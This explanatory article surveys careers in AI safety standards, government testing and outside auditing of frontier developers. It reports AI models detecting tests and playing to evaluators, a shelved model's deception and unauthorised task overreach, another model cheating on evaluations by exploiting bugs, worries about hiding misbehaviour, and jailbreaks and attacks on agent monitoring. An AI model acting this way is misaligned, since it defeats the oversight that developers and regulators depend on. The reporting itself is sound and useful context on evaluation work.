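# Careers in AI safety standards and monitoring

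## Why would standards and monitoring reduce the risk from AI?

People who work in AI safety standards and monitoring write safety requirements for the companies that build AI, check whether the companies meet them, and enforce them where they can. A standard here means a written requirement, voluntary or backed by law, that someone can check a developer or an AI system against. Monitoring means doing those checks by testing a model, reading a company's documents or inspecting its practices. Most of this work concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

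Much of the testing consists of dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. An evaluator might test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it can copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. A test result doesn't reduce risk by itself, so developers pair it with an if-then commitment, which is a promise to have stated safeguards in place or stop work if a model shows a stated capability. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the commitment also covers development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Some of the testing is done by third-party evaluators,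 which are organisations outside the developer. They are usually called auditors when they check against a stated standard.

In June 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued for standards and monitoring in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He listed them among four kinds of work that could lower the risk from AI systems with aims their developers did not intend. The other three were alignment research (getting the aims right), building a successful but careful AI company, and information security. Karnofsky's wife is a co-founder and the president of the AI company Anthropic, and he disclosed in the post that she owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on its safety policy.

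Karnofsky thought that people worried about existential risk put little emphasis on standards and information security, but he considered personal fit a reasonable guide for most people choosing among the four options. His post lists no jobs, but his account of how the work would succeed includes standard setters, evaluation designers and auditors, which implies a need for several kinds of talent.

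### A small success and a large one

Karnofsky calls his list a playbook because he thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding catastrophe even without a plan, so each kind of work can improve the odds a bit on its own. He describes what a little progress on standards would look like, and what a lot would look like.

The small success starts with someone writing a rough, voluntary standard. In Karnofsky's deliberately oversimplified example, the standard applies to a model that could replicate on its own. If the model got hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it could plausibly run thousands of copies, fund them with tens of millions of dollars, and keep going even if a few private companies tried to shut it down. The standard bars the developer from deploying such a model, or scaling up significantly, without strong assurances of security and alignment. For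 security, reputable outsiders try to break into the company's systems. For alignment, the company publicly explains why it believes the model is aligned, addresses the main reasons this is hard to know, and takes public comments, perhaps with an outside review as well. Karnofsky would accept a capability test run by an auditor, by the company with an auditor probing the method, or by the company alone, at the risk that a whistleblower exposes a false result.

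Several top companies then sign up because they mean well, want to shape regulation they expect anyway, or want the publicity. After that, it looks odd not to sign. The holdouts get worse reputations and have more trouble attracting staff and customers, and the standard spreads, as animal welfare pledges have among food companies.

A company can pick a lenient auditor or break the spirit of the standard, and if it abandons the standard, it only has to disclose that. Karnofsky still expects the standard to help because, with it in place, scaling up a model that nobody can show to be safe risks bad press and unhappy employees. Companies then have more reason to make do with less capable models while their leaders put real effort into alignment. They are also eager to use any attractive approach to alignment, whether it comes from inside or outside the companies.

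If standards and monitoring succeed on a large scale, voluntary compliance by a handful of companies would first support a small profession of people who set standards, design evaluations and audit. Karnofsky's impression is that governments prefer to take over what already works, so a government that decided to regulate would hire from this profession and copy its frameworks. The rules would then become harder to dodge, perhaps because government-authorised auditors would have wide discretion to declare a system unsafe. The United States, possibly with other governments, would enforce the standards abroad, using anything from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare. Building a dangerous AI would still be possible, but difficult and risky. Everyone would slow down, and investment in alignment would rise. If that investment yielded little, limited AI might at least become commercially competitive.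 Ideally, the first roughly human-level systems would be safe enough to help people develop better standards and better ways of enforcing them.

### The objections

A common complaint is that companies will game any standard they would plausibly accept. Karnofsky mostly agrees but replies that gameable rules can still change behaviour a lot. In a footnote, he qualifies this reply with a comment from Carl Shulman, a researcher whose thinking he credits for much of the post.

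Shulman's point is about growth. Campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified crops cut adoption of those technologies by more than half, and the countries that went ahead did not take over the world's food supply a few years later. AI is different because effective compute, roughly the computing power behind a model adjusted for better algorithms, grows fourfold or more each year. Suppose that the standard stops the leading developers at some level of compute, and that enforcement holds a defector to 1/*k* of that level. If the defector's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches the leaders' level after *t* years, where *g* to the power *t* equals *k*. So:

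*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*)

If enforcement holds a defector to 1/16 of the resources (*k* = 16) and growth is fourfold a year (*g* = 4), the delay is 2.77 / 1.39, or two years. Shulman thinks growth will probably speed up as AI gets more advanced, though not necessarily to tenfold a year. At that rate, the same enforcement would give a delay of 2.77 / 2.30, or about 1.2 years. At fourfold growth, holding the defector to 1/256 instead of 1/16 only doubles the delay, to four years. Rules that slowed growth to twofold a year would also give four years, with the defector still at 1/16.

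Shulman still thinks the delay is worthwhile, because an extra three, six or twelve months might be enough to solve alignment or learn to interpret a model's reasoning. On this view, the value of a standard with gaps depends on what other people do with the delay, so the case for standards depends on the case for alignment research more than the list of four suggests.

AI models can also game standards themselves, a problem that Karnofsky's discussion of standards does not cover. Paul Christiano, who did much to start third-party evaluation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator appears to want. That weakens any standard that relies on test results, even when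 the company running the test is honest.

Another objection is that standards slow down careful and law-abiding developers and let careless ones overtake them. Karnofsky called this a serious risk in 2023, but replied that less cautious companies might struggle to get top talent and customers, which would slow them down or push them to adopt standards of their own, and that regulation might eventually bind everyone. By July 2025 he was describing nearly the opposite effect on hiring. He told Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that if Anthropic announced it was slowing down, some rivals would think "This is awesome!" and would find it easier to recruit people who want to be at the frontier. Both statements can be true, since the first assumes that several top companies have already committed and the second is about a company acting alone. But a careful company is more likely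 to be acting alone, and in that case the 2023 reply about talent doesn't help.

Karnofsky rejects the last objection, that standards will fail internationally because treaties are so hard to get. He notes that the United States has imposed things on other countries through soft power, threats and cyberwarfare without treaties or permission, and he expects that it could do quite a lot in a high-stakes case. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) recounts how the US government imposed export controls in June 2026 that led Anthropic to take models offline. Officials had first threatened the controls after learning, by the White House's account, that an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the company's Mythos model. This shows that the government can stop a frontier model within days. But the case involved an American company and concerned who had access to the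 model, and no safety standard defined when such force was justified. Nobody has yet tried to impose standards on a foreign developer in the way Karnofsky describes.

### What became of the voluntary policies

The first steps of this small success came quickly. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, to develop and pitch responsible scaling policies, which are sets of if-then commitments. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. It defined "AI Safety Levels", each a package of safeguards that a model would need once its capabilities passed a certain point. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

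Governments then partly copied them. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act make frontier developers write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, treats the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, in turn explains how the company's practices line up with the Californian and European requirements, and credits METR's original proposal as one of its sources. The 2023 prediction was therefore fairly accurate, but the laws mostly adopted the duty to have a policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that no regulation has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions. He has found policymakers much more willing to require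 what companies already do than what none of them does.

It is harder to judge from outside whether the policies changed what companies do, and the most detailed testimony comes from Karnofsky. He believes the policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. This took filters in the production systems, decisions about which customers to exempt, and arrangements with the partners who also serve the models. The policy gave busy people in many departments a shared reason to cooperate on this work, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He is more critical of the policy's effect on security. He thinks it pushed staff towards a few prominent measures against theft of model weights, perhaps at the expense of many small, unglamorous fixes.

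On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the part of the policy that most resembled the "no significant scale-up" rule in the playbook. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 has no such unilateral commitment. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, a "roadmap" of its own safety goals that it will grade itself on, and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

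Anthropic had three main reasons for easing its safety restrictions. First, the capability thresholds proved ambiguous. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Second, some safeguards for the higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. Third, government action had been slow. Competition also mattered, even to a careful developer like Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

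Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it since February 2025. He argues that the pause commitment damaged the monitoring because declaring that a model had crossed a line would force Anthropic to stop, which put everyone involved under enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He does not think that staff made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself. He adds that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies, and that METR's first description of them included an escape clause in case other developers rushed ahead.

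Many people disagreed. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some no longer give any weight to companies' safety commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Another comment there disputes a description of Karnofsky as consistent over time, because he once wrote a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

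Karnofsky has consistently treated these policies as drafts. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) argued for releasing risk-management practices early and improving them by iteration, as companies do with products. In the 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he listed three ways a frontier company could reduce risk: developing cheap safety measures that others might copy, prototyping policies that regulators could mandate, and gathering data on what advanced AI can do. He did not list stopping development, and in 2026 he wrote that he does not believe any frontier company will pause or significantly slow development because of a policy like this.

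That is a real retreat from the 2023 scenario, even though that scenario let a company walk away if it admitted doing so. Leaders still face the pressure of a public goal that they would be embarrassed to miss, and Karnofsky thinks this pressure was responsible for most of the benefit all along. He may be right, but he is defending his employer's decision and his own. The jailbreak goal was also achievable without too much sacrifice, so it is little evidence of what embarrassment can do when a safeguard requires a very large one. Compliance is also harder to check because the text keeps changing. Anthropic's list of versions shows three more revisions by 26 May 2026.

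OpenAI provided a contrasting case in September. At the start of the month, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards for the release. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done.

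So a company under heavy competitive pressure did hold back a product because of its own safety tests. This is better evidence for voluntary standards than most sceptics would have predicted after February. But holding back one release is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development, and OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision itself. On the same day, OpenAI proposed going further. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). This is close to the public explanation in Karnofsky's sketch, but it would be required at an earlier stage. OpenAI calls the full version an aspiration.

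### Whether people moved into government

Karnofsky also predicted that governments would hire from the voluntary field, and Christiano is the clearest example. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and started the evaluation project that became METR. In April 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce named him head of AI safety at the government's AI Safety Institute (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The institute was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His job was to design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security, which was much the same work as before but with government backing.

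Christiano did not stay, and by November 2026 Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, was introducing him as head of the Alignment Research Center again and a new member of OpenAI's board. Others had shorter stints. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, took over the same government unit in April 2026 and lost the post after four days, as Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* attributes the removal to his ties to Anthropic. The playbook has governments hiring people away from the voluntary field for their expertise. The government did this with Burns, but on that account his background at a frontier developer then counted against him.

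## What do people do at government institutes and standards bodies?

Christiano and Burns both joined a government unit that tests AI models. Other people in this field write standards or enforce the law. The jobs differ most in what happens when a developer ignores the result. At the federal level in the United States, usually nothing happens. Since 2 August 2026, European Union officials have been able to fine companies that develop the most capable models.

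### Writing a standard

The least formal standards come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, which publishes mostly voluntary technical guidance. NIST's job advertisement *AI Standards Architect* (2026) is a fair example of the work. The successful applicant would research and draft guidelines on evaluating and securing AI models, and on the protocols used by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). They would also run technical working groups, compile comments on each draft, settle technical disagreements and deal with outside standards organisations.

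NIST usually publishes a draft guideline, takes public comments, and revises the text itself. No outside body has to approve the guideline, so it can appear fairly quickly. Developers aren't legally required to follow it. It may still matter if a customer writes it into a contract, or if a court treats it as evidence of what a careful company would do, but NIST can't make either happen.

Formal standards bodies need agreement from many countries. At the two main global ones, ISO and IEC, national standards bodies send experts to a joint committee on AI, which drafts the standards. A final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Companies can hire auditors to certify that they meet some of these standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation. Compliance is voluntary unless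 a law or contract requires it.

CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, work in a similar way, but their standards can gain legal weight. The first one written for the EU's AI Act is EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard sets requirements for a quality management system, roughly the procedures a provider follows to make sure its AI systems meet the law.

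The European Commission, the EU's executive, requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, and a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC took on the drafting. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Christian Grafenauer from Germany served as convenor, the person who leads a drafting group. StandICT.eu is an EU-funded programme that supports experts who do this kind of work. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also credits experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, with contributing from the beginning.

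The draft then went to a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies gather comments and vote. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the Slovenian edition of the draft, dated 1 January 2026. Normally the drafters would then revise the text and the national bodies would vote again. But the AI standards were late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to allow publication straight after a positive enquiry vote, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*.

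The Commission took the last step. It reviews each finished standard and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal, and it cited EN 18286 on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission explains in a reply published by the European Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on a cited standard automatically count as complying with the corresponding law. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity, and a standard of this type a harmonised standard. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, and an authority can rebut it with evidence. A company can ignore the standard, but then it has to show another way that it meets the law.

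This took almost three and a half years from request to citation. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, the lower of the two rates in Shulman's argument, the effective compute behind the leading models would have grown more than a hundredfold in that time. The delay may not matter much for a standard about company procedures, which go out of date slowly, but it would be a serious problem for a standard that specified which tests to run on a frontier model.

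The drafting is also hard for outsiders to follow. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

For someone worried about misaligned AI, a bigger drawback is that EN 18286 is mainly for providers of "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for uses such as screening job applicants, rather than for developers of frontier models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview last updated in October 2026.

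Frontier models are covered by the Act's separate rules on general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, long before a standards committee could have finished, and companies had little settled practice for a committee to write down. So the Act lets providers show compliance by following a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, which has not yet happened for these models. Independent experts drafted the code in under a year, with comments from companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

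The code is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it is meeting its duties. Companies that don't sign have to satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means. The code is the closest thing in Europe to the standards in Karnofsky's playbook, and it was written outside the formal standards bodies.

### Testing models for a government

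The Biden administration set up the American testing unit as the US AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes that office as focused on defining the risks of AI and offering guidance on reducing them. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI, saying in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

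Lutnick's version of the unit still tested models, but it was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The examples given were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and did not include misaligned AI. The unit's new jobs were to compare American systems with those of adversaries and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the change seems to be mostly in name. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, mentions seventeen tasks the unit received under the president's AI Action Plan, and the current careers page describes the same seventeen as still relevant.

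NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six small teams. The Cyber team tests whether models can find software vulnerabilities, write the code to exploit them and automate parts of an attack. Chem/Bio evaluates models on tasks such as predicting and designing biological molecules, and builds benchmarks to track their progress. Frontier Assessment evaluates the general capabilities of American and foreign models. Its staff work with developers to test models before release, build the infrastructure for running large tests quickly, and write reports and briefings for the rest of the government.

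Agent Security attacks AI agents, both by hand and automatically, to see whether someone can hijack them or get around their safeguards. It also assesses reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Of the six teams, Agent Security's work comes closest to the problem Karnofsky had in mind. Applied Systems studies AI in real use, such as how much more productive it makes people, and checks whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. The Partnerships team, which was hiring the standards architect, manages the agreements with developers, drafts guidelines and works with international standards bodies.

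All the testing depends on developers agreeing to it. The unit announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the unit had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

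Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This makes the tests more informative, because when a model refuses to answer a dangerous question, testers learn little about whether it could. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The result, in NIST's words, is "voluntary product improvements". A company that dislikes a finding can release the model anyway. The government does have ways to stop it, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, but it used export controls, which the testing unit has no power to impose.

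The unit's independence is also in doubt. It formally reports to the director of NIST. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the unit's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI.

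*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who would not give their names. Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise the unit's decisions, and that the unit's findings might be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, but sent a statement about its new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

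Neither story gives an example of an altered finding, but outsiders would have trouble noticing one because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking in August why it stopped. CAISI also has no permanent director to defend its work. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in.

The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, does similar work with far more money. CAISI gets $10 million a year, which the AP puts at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, implying a British budget of around $80 million. The institute also has unusually good access to American models for a foreign government body. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to American organisations in April 2026, it made an exception for the institute, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

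The same article describes the institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a fairly good example of what this job can achieve. Its staff found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which they estimated would take an expert 20 hours. They also tested the safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from accessing such abilities. With six hours of expert effort, they developed a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different requests.

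OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly check the final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The institute's testers probably made GPT-5.5 safer, but they had no power to delay the release until they were sure. More money would let the institute test faster but would not give it that power. Unlike CAISI's recent work, the findings were at least public, so other people could see what remained unverified.

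### Enforcing the law

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can make demands that companies must obey. It could not impose fines during the first year of model providers' duties, but it has been able to since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels that day as the world's top AI regulator. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) notes that national authorities also help enforce the Act.

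An AI Office case would typically start with a request for documents and information. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if officials want to investigate a large-scale risk, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. The Act lets them require access to the model, including its source code. They can then require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the market.

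The maximum fine is 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Withholding information or refusing access can itself lead to a fine. The British testers had no such penalty to rely on when they could not check OpenAI's final safeguards.

These powers create work for both engineers and lawyers. Technical staff have to decide what to request from a company, run or supervise evaluations, and judge whether the company's own tests support its conclusions. They also need to keep up with the technology. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work and on developments in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

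Lawyers have to work out what loosely worded duties require in practice. For example, one commitment in the code of practice covers who in a company is responsible for managing severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets it using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law, the purpose of the rule, and practice in other safety-critical industries.

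The company has to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors risk management, and who provides assurance that the system works. It must describe these roles in its safety framework and give the people in them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The analysis ends with a detailed checklist. Without something like it, a company could name a person for each role but leave them unable to do the job.

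It is not yet clear how far the Office's powers cover what happens inside a developer before a model is released. Uuk reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except testing "in real world conditions", so a company could dispute whether the Act covers an incident that happened during a test. This will stay uncertain until the Commission settles such a case, and much of the danger from a misaligned model could arise before release.

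The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Office. In September, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. In April, Transformer described an Illinois bill that would go beyond the California and New York laws by requiring verification that companies follow their own safety policies. That verification would create jobs closer to inspection than any at CAISI today.

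## What do outside auditors do, and how independent are they?

In the United States, a few nonprofits and small companies do much of the outside checking of frontier developers, at the developers' invitation. The best known is METR, the Berkeley nonprofit that grew out of Christiano's evaluation project. Although people often call these organisations auditors, most of them test models, read internal documents and interview staff, then publish their own judgement of the risk rather than check the developer against a stated standard.

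### From testing models to working inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only when it was finished and about to be released. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 this way. Anthropic gave METR ten business days to send requests to the model and read its reasoning. METR ran a few tests, including one where the model did open-ended research and wrote it up, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR's review was published as a short summary in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

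Other evaluators specialise in one danger. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, has helped write tests of how well models solve virology problems.

An evaluator can also review a developer's own risk report, sometimes without running any tests. The reviewer reads the company's argument that the risk is acceptable and judges whether the evidence supports it. For one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought a survey of how staff used the models was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

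Some reviews are more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report of August. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. These reviews come out two or three months after the reports they cover, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

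An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on things that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers all of its AI agents. Apollo gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test.

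Some embedded projects are narrow. METR's *Updates* lists one for March 2026 in which a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI.

### Testing GPT-5.6 Sol from outside

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates what testing a finished model can miss. OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, access to its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and answers to questions about its capabilities. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

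The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded those attempts. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, mainly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities.

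METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, since that suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if a later model misbehaved less, it might only have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR says evaluators can't rule this out by testing a model before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR had an informal understanding that the teams were checking only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

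### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimates how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. This matters because if AI does much of the work of building better models, a developer might improve its models faster than anyone can check them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators put in roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), they got more access than they had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

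Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The unreleased models affected this result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models makes that argument hard to defend.

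METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Other ways of analysing the index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

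The team guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate of improvement doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, without AI Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is substantially uncertain about this split but confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Many of the benchmarks are close to saturated, and it is unclear how well the scores reflect what the models can do in the real world.

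Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence its team had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table describing what it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

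These terms were still better than OpenAI's in June. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and state how far they depended on redacted evidence. But readers can't check the reasoning, and the public analysis alone is compatible with an acceleration of only 10%, so anyone who accepts the estimate of a factor of about two is largely trusting METR's judgement.

The access did let METR catch something that outsiders would have missed. Anthropic said publicly in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated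 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and adds that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. On 15 October the company announced that it had brought in six METR employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six got company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom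 to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations, each with its own project.

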